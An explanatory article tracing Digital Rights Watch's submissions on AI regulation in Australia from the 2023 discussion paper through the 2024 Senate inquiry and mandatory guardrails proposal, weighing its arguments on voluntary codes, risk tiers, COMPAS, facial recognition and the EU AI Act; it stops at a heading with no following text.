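# Digital Rights Watch's submissions on safe and responsible AI and mandatory guardrails in Australia

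## The 2023 discussion paper and the case against voluntary codes

Digital Rights Watch is an Australian charity, founded in 2016, that campaigns for digital rights, which it regards as human rights exercised online. It has been writing to government about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least April 2022. *Submission Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law 2024* (2024) refers to a series of its earlier submissions to departments and Senate committees. The group mainly argues that Parliament should govern AI through binding law that starts from people's rights. It considers voluntary standards too weak, meaning published good practice that organisations may ignore without legal penalty. The government proposed mandatory rules in 2024, dropped them in 2025, and announced mandatory safeguards for the most capable AI models in November 2026.

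### Australian law in 2023 and the department's risk table

In mid-2023 Australia had no federal human rights act and no statute written for AI. The lawyers Mellis and Thomas (2023) explained in *An AI balancing act* that existing law applied to AI indirectly. The Privacy Act 1988, then under review, applied where a system used personal information. The Australian Consumer Law covered AI as a consumer product, and the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 covered AI that worked as a medical device. The federal government had also published an AI Ethics Framework in November 2019, which contained eight voluntary principles for designing, developing and implementing AI.

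On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a consultation on its discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". The industry minister, Ed Husic, said in *Safe and responsible AI* that Australia already had some safeguards and that the government wanted to know whether they were fit for purpose. The Australian Government's catalogue summary (2023) lists labour market effects, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses as outside the paper's scope. Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) reproduces all 20 of the department's questions, including whether any high-risk applications should be banned completely, how bans would affect the technology sector and trade, and whether the rules should be voluntary or mandatory.

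The department also proposed a draft risk-based approach, in which regulatory duties grow stricter as the assessed risk of a system or use rises. Its core was a three-tier table (Box 4 in the Discussion Paper). The version below follows the summary in King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*.

| Tier | Expected impact | Main duties | Examples |
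|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Spam filters, computer chess, chatbots that direct consumers to service options |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Fuller self-assessment, plain-language notices, extra risk management | First-stage checks on business loan applicants, generative AI that assesses students, chatbots that direct people to emergency services |
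| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations, extra risk management | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

An organisation would rate its own system and apply the duties for that tier. Outside experts would review only systems in the top tier, so a company that rated its system "medium" would avoid independent review.

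### The argument against voluntary codes

Digital Rights Watch submitted its sixteen-page response, *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), on 26 July 2023, the closing date. The group called the eight AI Ethics Principles "functionally ineffective" because they lack detail. An organisation reading the principle about fairness learns what it should value but not how to achieve it. The group preferred the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which suggests technical measures for each principle. However, the NIST framework is also voluntary. Better drafting could fix the vagueness of the Australian principles, so this criticism does not by itself show that Australia needed a law.

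The group then cited research as showing that principles and codes of ethics have "minimal impact" on the engineers who build AI systems. Its source was Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, which relied on an experiment in McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The experimenters tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read eleven scenarios about issues such as user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers, and stated how they would respond. Reviewing the code beforehand made no significant difference to their responses. "We were unable to find any effect", Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service.

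This result is narrower than the submission suggests. The participants answered hypothetical questions about software work in general, with nothing at stake, under a code that was not specific to AI. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies that support the same conclusion, so the finding probably isn't a fluke. The experiment is decent evidence that reading an ethics code changes little, but it did not compare a code with a legal duty, so it gives no estimate of how much more a statute would change.

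The stronger argument against voluntary codes is that they can't be enforced. Digital Rights Watch conceded that voluntary schemes may work for organisations that want to show they use AI in a trustworthy way and so build credibility with their stakeholders. But a company that sees no such benefit, or that profits from the conduct a code discourages, can ignore the code because there is no regulatory "stick" to stop it.

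The group's Australian example was the voluntary code on misinformation. The submission gave it one sentence, citing a March 2022 news report in which the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator, warned that the code had failed to stop all harms. This is only modest evidence against voluntary codes, since few codes of any kind stop all harms and the group offered no binding scheme for comparison.

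Co-regulation does supply a stick. Under that arrangement industry drafts codes, and a public regulator then registers and enforces them. Digital Rights Watch had watched this happen under the Online Safety Act and came away with three objections:

- The process can take a very long time.
- It hands a lot of power to industry and the regulator to decide what the best approach is.
- It can produce requirements that go beyond the original Act, with little public debate and without the human rights assessment that accompanies a bill in Parliament.

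The worry about industry's power suggests that codes are too weak, but the last objection is that they may demand too much without Parliament's scrutiny. That objection also bears on the group's own plan. Digital Rights Watch wanted technical standards to accompany an AI law, and in a companion article Mellis and Thomas (2023) describe such standards as the work of experts in industry-led organisations. Parliament is unlikely to write all the detailed rules itself, so some would have to come from elsewhere.

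Mellis and Thomas also give the usual argument for industry schemes, that they are often faster to set up than legislation and easier to change. The group's experience with the Online Safety Act counts against the claim about speed, at least when a regulator is involved. Still, the submission did not reject co-regulation outright, but asked the department to "consider ways to account for" its faults. Samantha Floreani (2023), the group's program lead, was blunter in *Submission*, a web summary that followed in August: "We don't trust AI companies to self-regulate."

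### What the group found wrong with the risk table

Digital Rights Watch generally supported a risk-based approach, but it thought Box 4 was too crude a version of one, mainly because the table used a single scale for the risks of a technology and the risks of its use. The group compared this with how Australia regulates motor vehicles, with safety standards and required features for the car and separate rules for driving, such as speed limits and laws against driving drunk or underage.

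The criticism is partly fair. The department's table took some account of use, rating a chatbot that directs shoppers to a service as low risk and one that directs people to emergency services as medium risk. But it did not include separate duties for the model underneath both chatbots, the equivalent of the safety standard for the car.

The group also doubted that anyone could place a system in the right tier beforehand. Classifying potential harm as "reversible" or "irreversible" requires a forecast, and AI systems can cause harm quickly, at scale and in ways their makers did not anticipate. Their behaviour can also change with new data or when somebody integrates them into a different environment. The group therefore wanted monitoring and repeated risk assessments.

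Digital Rights Watch also worried that systems individually rated as low risk may, over time, change how people spend or gamble, and that some gather more and more personal information about each user. A table that grades one system at a time will not show these cumulative effects.

The group proposed several further factors for setting the level of risk:

- whether the system operates in a critical sector, such as healthcare, welfare, housing, insurance, employment, education, political processes or the legal system, with law enforcement in a higher category by default
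- whether it uses sensitive information or attributes that discrimination law protects
- whether it makes decisions or predictions about vulnerable or marginalised people

Some of the department's examples would get a higher risk rating under this test. AI that evaluates job applicants or students was medium risk in the draft, and employment and education are both on the group's list. The data factor is harder to apply. In the body of the submission, the group said that any system using personal information should carry a higher risk status. Read literally, that would include an ordinary spam filter, which has to process people's email. The formal recommendation mentions only sensitive information and protected attributes, which seems more workable. None of the added factors deals with accumulation, because systems are still graded one by one. Repeated assessment would help only if the assessor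 looked at several systems together.

The group wanted an "unacceptable risk" category of prohibited practices above the top tier. It took the idea from the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and cited its examples: manipulating the behaviour of people or vulnerable groups, social scoring (classifying people by their behaviour, status or personal characteristics), and real-time remote biometric identification. Under the three tiers alone, an organisation could deploy almost anything lawful once it had completed the required paperwork. With prohibitions, a risk-based approach begins to resemble a rights-based one, in which some limits apply whatever process a company has followed.

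Gradient Institute agreed in its own submission that the draft failed to target controls at the risks of particular applications. Unlike Digital Rights Watch, it also complained that the department had overlooked new dangers to public safety from highly capable "frontier" models. Digital Rights Watch urged the department not to let talk of existential risk distract it from harms already happening, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

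### Regulating AI through its data

Much of the submission is about privacy law. AI systems need data for training, testing and input, so a law that controls the data also controls what developers can build. As the group put it, "By regulating the data, we regulate the fuel". It gave the example of an order the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in May 2023, which would stop Amazon's Ring camera business from profiting from data it had collected unlawfully.

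Digital Rights Watch's argument begins with who first collected the data, how, and for what purpose. Developers often reuse personal information collected for another purpose or buy it from data brokers, so tighter limits on secondary use and on brokers' sales would cut off some of the supply. The group also suggested requiring AI providers to declare the data sources for their foundation models, including data later used for fine-tuning, so that regulators and researchers could examine them.

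Controls on collection can miss information that a company infers. Facebook, for example, had long been able to predict users' sexuality and political beliefs from their behaviour on the site. The federal privacy regulator's guidance already treated such inferences as "collection via creation", which would bring them under the privacy principles. Digital Rights Watch wanted Parliament to write this into the Privacy Act by updating the definition of personal information.

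Proxy variables are a related problem. A lender might delete race from its data but keep postcodes. If people of different races tend to live in different areas, a machine learning system can pick up the pattern from postcodes and still treat applicants differently by race. The group again proposed amending the Privacy Act, including its definition of personal information, its treatment of supposedly de-identified data, and its rules on transparency. Those changes might help to expose a proxy, but a company could handle all its data lawfully and still discriminate. Anti-discrimination law, which the group also wanted to strengthen, therefore looks like the more direct remedy.

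The submission also covers leakage, in which a model that fits its training data too closely may reproduce parts of it, either by accident or because an attacker extracts them. The group wanted providers to guard against this before release and the Privacy Act to offer redress when they failed. It acknowledged that privacy law cannot solve every problem with AI, and that some systems handle no personal information.

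### The remedies

The main recommendation was an AI-specific law in line with the EU's AI Act, alongside stronger privacy, copyright, defamation and consumer law. One reason was that companies operating in several countries face conflicting rules, and many pick one law or standard as a baseline and accept the risk of breaching the others. The group said consistency with the leading international instruments would reduce that problem and attract trade and investment.

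The group wanted a federal Human Rights Act to accompany that law. The Act would require Parliament to consider human rights when it legislated on AI, and would give people a way to seek justice when an automated system violated their rights. A separate charter of digital rights and principles, modelled on a European declaration, would explain how existing rights apply to new technology. The group also proposed a Joint Standing Committee on Digital Affairs and a Minister for Digital Capabilities to build expertise in Parliament and the public service.

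For individuals, the submission proposed three rights over automated decision-making (ADM), the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person or to do a substantial part of making it:

- a right to object to ADM and opt out of it
- a right to have a decision reviewed, and to appeal, where a machine made it wholly or partly
- a right to an accessible, plain-language explanation of how the system works, how it reached the decision and what personal information it used

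The list is short and leaves much unspecified. Mellis and Thomas note that EU data protection law regulates automated decision-making where it has a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. Digital Rights Watch set no such threshold, so on its face its right to opt out would cover trivial decisions as well as the refusal of a benefit. A statute would presumably need a threshold to exclude trivial decisions.

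The group recommended strict limits on one-to-one facial recognition, which checks a single claimed identity, and a ban on one-to-many systems that enable real-time or mass surveillance. One-to-many recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with a database of many people. The ban is broader in Floreani's summary, where it covers one-to-many recognition or any real-time use. The group also praised a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue companies that misuse their biometric information, so that enforcement does not depend on a regulator alone.

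### An industry reply

The contrast with industry was smaller than one might expect. Insurtech Australia's *Submission to Discussion Paper* (2023), on behalf of insurance technology firms, favoured guidance, public education and sector-by-sector rules built on existing law. It argued that an overarching AI statute would be rigid, overlap with laws already in force and stifle innovation. Yet the association conceded that no Australian law specifically regulated how companies develop and use AI, and that the existing framework "can only help consumers after harm has been suffered". These two points make up most of the case for preventive regulation, but the association still declined to endorse legislation on AI development.

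The association suggested a compromise in which companies would choose whether to sign a code, a public register would list the signatories, and the code would be enforceable against them. This would add the penalty that voluntary codes lack, but it would not bind companies that never sign, which is the harder part of Digital Rights Watch's objection to address.

The association accepted that some applications might deserve prohibition but opposed complete bans on social scoring and facial recognition. It suggested that insurers might one day use social scores to assess a customer's risk, and facial recognition to read a customer's mood during a service call. It called the mood-reading example "more innocuous". A rights group would be unlikely to agree, which shows why the two sides wanted different people to decide what to prohibit.

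### The interim response of January 2024

The consultation drew over 500 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. The government replied on 17 January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), which reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. The government itself accepted that existing laws do not adequately prevent AI harms before they occur, and committed to consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings.

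The government's response included two of Digital Rights Watch's criticisms of the risk table as limitations identified in submissions: frameworks cannot reliably predict risk, and categories capture context poorly. The government kept the risk-based approach and promised more work on defining "high risk". It also listed public reporting on training data as a possible requirement, close to what the group had asked for, and pointed to privacy reforms already under way. The government mostly attributed these points to submissions in general, so there is no way to tell how much any one group influenced it.

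The government recorded calls to prohibit behavioural manipulation, social scoring and real-time, wide-scale facial recognition, but did not commit to any of these bans. Its planned actions on preventing harm and strengthening the law did not include a Human Rights Act, a digital rights charter or a right to opt out of automated decision-making.

Even the commitment to mandatory rules was tentative. The government said in one passage that it would consider "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another "whether" they were. Husic's *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* left open whether the safeguards would come through amendments to existing laws or a new AI law. The immediate measures were an expert advisory group, work on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and a voluntary AI Safety Standard. The government justified the standard by saying businesses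 found the many existing principles hard to navigate and wanted practical steps. Digital Rights Watch had made much the same complaint about the Ethics Principles, and the government first responded with a more detailed voluntary document.

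## The 2024 Senate inquiry: evidence of harm, enforcement and the European model

On 26 March 2024, two months after the government's interim response, the Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. It asked the committee to examine the opportunities and impacts of AI for Australia, including bias and error, overseas approaches to AI risk, threats to democracy and environmental effects. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings, according to its final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

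Digital Rights Watch lodged submission 156 on 17 May 2024, and its chair, Elizabeth O'Shea, gave evidence in July. Much of its *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) repeats the 2023 case for privacy reform, rights over automated decisions and a Human Rights Act. The submission adds a longer list of harms, an argument about enforcement, and a more critical view of the EU's AI Act.

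### The evidence of harm

The group's most prominent example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The group wrote that COMPAS was biased because it inaccurately predicted "that Black defendants were twice as likely to reoffend than white defendants". The submission cited ProPublica's investigation "Machine Bias" (2016) and a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, "The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism" (2018).

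That isn't what ProPublica found. Its reporters took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They then compared the tool's mistakes by race:

| Defendants | Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | Share of those who did reoffend whom COMPAS had rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
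| Black | 44.9% | 28.0% |
| White | 23.5% | 47.7% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The submission misreported this difference in false alarms as a prediction about Black defendants as a whole.

The rest of the group's sentence, which said COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice experience, is correct. Dressel and Farid gave online workers short descriptions of defendants from the same county, leaving out race. The workers' pooled judgments were right 67.0% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS. Their false positive rate was higher for Black defendants (37.1%) than for white defendants (27.2%), as was the rate for COMPAS on the same sample (40.4% and 25.4%).

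Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that a given score meant much the same for both races. In the Florida data, about 63% of the Black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, and about 59% of the white defendants. Both sides were right about the numbers, because the two measures of fairness pull against each other. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and *s* the share of its reoffenders whom the tool catches, then:

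false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

The recorded reoffending rate was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With *v* and *s* equal across the two groups, the group with the higher *p* must have more false alarms. A tool can therefore pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. Digital Rights Watch later proposes prohibiting "unfair treatment" by AI, but the submission does not specify which test a court should use.

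Digital Rights Watch reported that only one in seven live facial recognition matches by British police, or 15%, was correct, citing the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In a footnote, it conceded that police contest this, but added that their claims were hard to accept without detailed data. Much of the disagreement comes from whether accuracy is measured against the number of alerts or the number of faces scanned. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 faces and raise seven alerts, one of them correct. Only 14% of the alerts are right, but the system has wrongly flagged 0.06% of the people who walked past. Police tend to quote the second kind of figure, which is a better measure of how often a passer-by will face a false alert. The first is more useful to somebody an officer has just stopped. The submission also gives no dates for the matches, so the 15% is a weak guide to the software on sale in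 2024.

The same passage describes a New York case in which police had a poor image of a suspect and got no useful match. They searched instead with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought the suspect resembled, and arrested someone from the results. More accurate software would not have prevented this, but a rule about what officers may enter into the system might have. The case therefore supports the group's 2023 argument for regulating a technology and its use separately.

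Clearview AI, a US company, built a face-search service from photographs it had copied from the web. In November 2021 Australia's privacy regulator found that the company had breached Australians' privacy. Digital Rights Watch said Clearview did not appear to have complied with the findings and asked for a ban on its product. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that her office would take no further action against the company. Existing law covered Clearview's conduct, and the weakness was in enforcing it against a foreign company. A ban would face the same problem with Clearview, but it could stop Australian police and businesses from using the service.

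The submission gives Robodebt only a short paragraph, calling it "the obvious example" in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019 the federal government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments by averaging a person's annual income across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while they were unemployed and properly on benefits. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

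Robodebt is the strongest evidence of mass harm among these cases, but the averaging was ordinary arithmetic and needed no AI. The committee defined automated decision-making to include systems without AI, so Robodebt fell within its inquiry. Digital Rights Watch was less careful in its recommendations for a regulator and for a ban on unfair treatment, which both refer to "AI" systems and, read literally, would not cover Robodebt.

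### The enforcement gap

Digital Rights Watch agreed that discrimination, tort and consumer law already apply to AI, as opponents of a new AI law often point out. It called this view "incomplete", though, because those laws mostly depend on an injured person bringing a claim. That person must know that a system harmed them, identify the company or agency responsible, and show that the system caused the harm, which the group thought unrealistic for many AI harms. It added that when enforcement is weak, companies learn to treat compliance as a cost, or as unnecessary.

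Digital Rights Watch took its example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes software that scores families for the risk that a child will need to be removed. Such a tool may discriminate across a population without any single family being able to prove it, because families can't see each other's scores.

Evidence from other witnesses supports this. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that it had not comprehensively audited how far federal agencies use automated decision-making. If the government did not know where it used these systems, the people affected by them had little chance of finding out. Senators also struggled to get information from large companies. Amazon replied, "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data", and Meta did not answer whether it had trained AI on private messages from WhatsApp and Messenger.

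The submission also cites a 2019 accusation that Apple's credit card gave a woman a lower limit than a man with a similar credit rating. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The case is therefore poor evidence of harm. It better supports the argument for enforcement by a regulator, because settling the question required access to the lender's records that no individual customer had.

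Robodebt fits the argument less well. Its victims knew about the harm because they received debt notices. A test case and a class action eventually succeeded, but the victims had no quick way to stop the scheme.

The group proposed a dedicated regulator that could:

- demand information and supervise the use of AI systems
- impose fines and other remedies
- order a company to retrain a system when there were problems with where its data came from
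- restrain or prohibit uses that were unsafe or had produced documented unfair outcomes

Digital Rights Watch wanted individuals to have a right to redress, including compensation and perhaps standard sums for unfair treatment. It also suggested a new cause of action to address the "indignity" of such treatment, even when the harm was hard to quantify.

Standard sums would spare a claimant from proving a financial loss, but they wouldn't help someone who never learns that a machine treated them unfairly. The information powers would address that problem better, and they look like the strongest part of the submission. Retraining orders are less certain. They make sense for an Australian lender with a faulty credit model, but an overseas developer might withdraw its product or, like Clearview, not comply.

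Several witnesses agreed that Australia needed a specialist body. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted an independent AI commissioner, and the Australian Council of Social Service argued that responsibility for AI was scattered across too many agencies. The Actuaries Institute preferred guidance from existing regulators, which they could issue relatively quickly. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney wanted to equip those regulators to apply current law to AI. These plans could work together, because a health regulator will know more about medical software than a general AI office would, but somebody still has to oversee the systems that no existing regulator covers.

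### Second thoughts about the EU AI Act

In 2023 Digital Rights Watch recommended an Australian law in line with the EU's AI Act. By May 2024 it was describing the European approach as having "mixed results" and urging the committee not to repeat its mistakes, though it still welcomed the Act's outright bans. Readers can check its three criticisms against the text the EU adopted in 2024.

The first was that the Act lets industry identify the risk level of its own products. This is partly right. European lawmakers listed the high-risk uses in an annex, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. But Article 6 lets a provider conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, and it can't use this exemption if the system profiles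 people. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. Companies therefore have less discretion than the group suggested, though they still make the first decision and benefit if it is lenient.

The complaint about national security is accurate. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act still covers a system that police also use for ordinary law enforcement. The exclusion exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Australia's federal government is responsible for defence and national security, so it would need a different justification for copying the exclusion.

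The submission leaves out too much about general-purpose models. The group wrote that the Act does not classify generative models as high risk because they have many low-risk uses. It was right about the classification, but the Act regulates these models in a separate chapter. Their developers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which resembles the disclosure the group had asked for in 2023. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A product built on a general-purpose model can still count as high risk because of its use.

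Digital Rights Watch recommended treating the EU's high-risk list as a starting point for applications that Australia should ban or "highly" restrict. However, the EU permits high-risk systems if their providers meet certain duties, and many AI medical devices fall into that category. The same submission names medical science and the early detection of disease as areas where AI may do immense public good, but it gives drafters little help in deciding which uses deserve a ban and which need safeguards. Digital Rights Watch also wanted government and civil society to lead the design of the rules, with "minor input from the AI industry". This would limit lobbying, but regulators would still depend on companies for much of the technical detail.

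### The dispute over existential risk

The group repeated its 2023 warning that existential risk is a distraction. It also argued that much of the hype about AI, "both negative and positive", serves companies that would profit from widespread adoption under light regulation. It used the passage again in October in the short introduction to the submission on its website, *The opportunities and impacts for Australia* (2024).

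The evidence for this is thin. The submission cites two opinion pieces, one from *The Nation* and one credited to *The Washington Post*, though the link leads to the much smaller *Washington Spectator*. Some executives may like to talk about distant dangers because it makes their products sound powerful and postpones awkward questions about bias or copyright. But we can't tell whether a warning is true from a company's motive for repeating it.

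Warnings also came from outside the large AI companies. Good Ancestors Policy's 2023 submission to a state inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, describes the organisation as a charity dedicated to reducing existential risk. The charity told the Senate committee that Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The charity believed that signing had committed Australia to develop safety policies, support research and cooperate with other countries on these risks.

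Good Ancestors Policy asked for an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and work with similar bodies abroad. It also wanted Australia to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, told senators in August 2024 that the existing National AI Centre concentrated on getting businesses to adopt AI, which competed with a focus on safety.

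Harmony Intelligence, a technology startup, and Good Ancestors answered the senators' questions in writing. Their answers covered the funding and structure of a safety institute, deepfakes, workplace participation, and how the Canadian and EU AI laws might apply in Australia. Hunter Jay, an AI developer who had co-founded a fruit-harvesting robotics company, sent the committee a separate letter, *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk* (Jay, 2024). Jay worried that people were understating the gravity of AI development because the danger seemed fantastical.

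These proposals would increase government scrutiny of AI companies, which conflicts with the aim of securing a "low regulation environment". Large developers could still benefit if the rules burdened smaller rivals more, but Digital Rights Watch made a different argument. Concern about catastrophe can also coexist with concern about present harms. In 2023, Good Ancestors asked the government to cover misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as catastrophic risks.

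The inquiry offers a small test of the distraction claim. If present harms and catastrophic risks competed for attention in the committee's report, present harms got more of it. The committee began its discussion of risk with bias, discrimination and error, and gave frontier models and catastrophic risks four paragraphs. It gave automated decisions a whole chapter. The committee accepted that frontier models might pose severe threats to public safety, but it did not recommend a safety institute.

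### The committee's recommendations and the dissent

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published its final report in November 2024, after the government released its proposals for mandatory guardrails. The most important of the committee's 13 recommendations was for new, dedicated legislation covering high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The committee thought that only amending existing laws would leave gaps and produce inconsistent rules, and that Parliament would have to keep updating many separate Acts as the technology changed. It acknowledged that a single Act could duplicate existing law but judged the benefits to be greater.

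The committee recommended defining high-risk AI through general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples that would explicitly include general-purpose models. It went further than the EU on this point partly because of its experience with Amazon, Google and Meta, citing their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. It also recommended requiring developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works and giving people a right to meaningful information about significant automated decisions.

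The report cites submission 156 several times, describing the group's proposals for a Human Rights Act, a digital rights charter and a dedicated regulator, as well as its criticism of self-classification in the EU. In the passage on disclosing training data, the footnotes credit "HRW", the abbreviation for Human Rights Watch, a different organisation that made its own submission. The committee adopted neither the Human Rights Act nor the regulator, and it recommended no outright bans on types of AI. The closest it came to the regulator was a body to monitor automated decisions in government services, an idea it took from the Robodebt Royal Commission. The committee and the group both supported a standalone AI law, but many other witnesses had also asked for one, so this is weak evidence of the group's influence.

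The committee's report quotes Digital Rights Watch on the "inappropriate collection and use of personal information". James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, the committee's two Coalition senators, repeated those words in their dissent when describing one of the greatest risks of large language models. They agreed with the group about the privacy problem but wanted a different solution.

McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, said an AI Act should be a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing law could not fill. They argued that such an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" at a time when productivity growth was close to zero. They also opposed the recommendation to treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high risk, and said a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the general principles were robust enough.

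The argument about the list is weak, because companies and regulators will disagree about how general principles apply. Several large developers had already objected to classifying their general-purpose models as high risk, and a list would settle that dispute in advance. The argument about cost deserves more attention, although the senators gave no estimate of what an AI Act would cost. They relied on forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy, but those forecasts did not estimate how much of that gain regulation would remove.

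McGrath and Reynolds also called the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy a disgrace, because it had admitted ten months earlier that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. David Pocock, an independent senator, was also impatient, but he wanted the guardrails legislation introduced in the next sitting period and a national AI safety centre funded. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report.

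## The 2024 guardrails proposal: enforcement, bans and a separate AI Act

On 5 September, almost three months before the Senate committee reported, the government published the rules it had promised to consult on. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), set out ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. They would bind developers, who build or adapt AI models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. A hospital that buys diagnostic software would be a deployer, and the company that built the software would be a developer.

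### Which systems would count as high-risk

The department replaced its three-tier table from 2023 with a single threshold. An organisation would decide whether its use of AI was high-risk by considering possible harm to:

- a person's human rights, under Australian or international law
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
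- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

Under a sixth principle, organisations were to weigh how severe and widespread those harms would be. Software that scans CVs to determine who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and may discriminate. A program that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance records probably wouldn't be.

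The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, complained in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) that it was unclear whether a system had to meet one principle or all of them to count as high-risk. The department had written only that organisations should consider the principles as a whole. The complaint seems fair, since almost any system poses some risk to somebody's rights. But the AIIA's proposed test of "imminent harm" would probably exclude slow or cumulative harms, such as when a recruitment tool gradually shuts a group out of an industry.

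In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed letting a company ask a regulator to review the risk rating it had given itself. That would help a cautious company, but it wouldn't catch one that wrongly rates itself as low-risk and never asks. Digital Rights Watch had criticised self-classification in the EU's AI Act in May 2024. It did not repeat the criticism in its guardrails submission, although without a fixed list of high-risk uses, companies might have had even more discretion than under the EU Act.

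The department treated general-purpose models separately because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use them. It defined them as models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and proposed applying the guardrails to all of them. It said it was concerned about "advanced, highly-capable" models, but the definition would also cover a small language model that answers questions for a furniture shop. AIIA objected for this reason, while the consumer group CHOICE, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), wanted the guardrails to cover every general-purpose model. The department also asked about a technical cut-off, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations. That would exclude the shop's model, though a fixed number may quickly become outdated as developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

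### The ten guardrails and the voluntary standard

In brief, the guardrails would have required organisations to:

1. publish an accountability process that covers governance, staff roles and compliance
2. identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can understand the system and intervene
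6. tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content
7. give affected people a way to complain or challenge a result
8. share information about risks with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. complete a conformity assessment, which certifies that the system meets the guardrails

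The department left open who would carry out that last assessment. It could be the developer itself, a third party or a government body.

The government released a voluntary version of the guardrails at the same time (Gradient Institute, 2024). The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) also had ten guardrails, and the first nine closely matched the mandatory ones. The tenth asked organisations to engage their stakeholders and consider their needs, in place of the conformity assessment. According to the department's *Introduction to the standard*, the standard was for all organisations and set expectations for what future legislation might look like. In October 2025 the department published simpler guidance that built on the standard and contained six practices.

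A business could therefore start early on most of what the law might require. But the voluntary standard had no certification step, and the proposed law had no separate guardrail on consulting the people affected. Farthing and colleagues wanted the law to include consultation too, along with a plan for safely shutting down each system.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

Option 1 would add the guardrails to existing laws, one law at a time. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, but the department expected agencies to write inconsistent rules and some to give AI a low priority.

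Option 2 would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, in framework legislation. Those definitions would have no force until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing powers, so a developer that current law does not cover could still avoid them.

Option 3 would put the definitions, duties and enforcement powers into one AI Act for the whole economy. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers, would oversee the Act. Where a sector's own law already met the same standard, that law would take precedence. The department modelled this option on a Canadian bill, which lapsed in January 2025 when Canada's Parliament was prorogued.

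### Digital Rights Watch's reply

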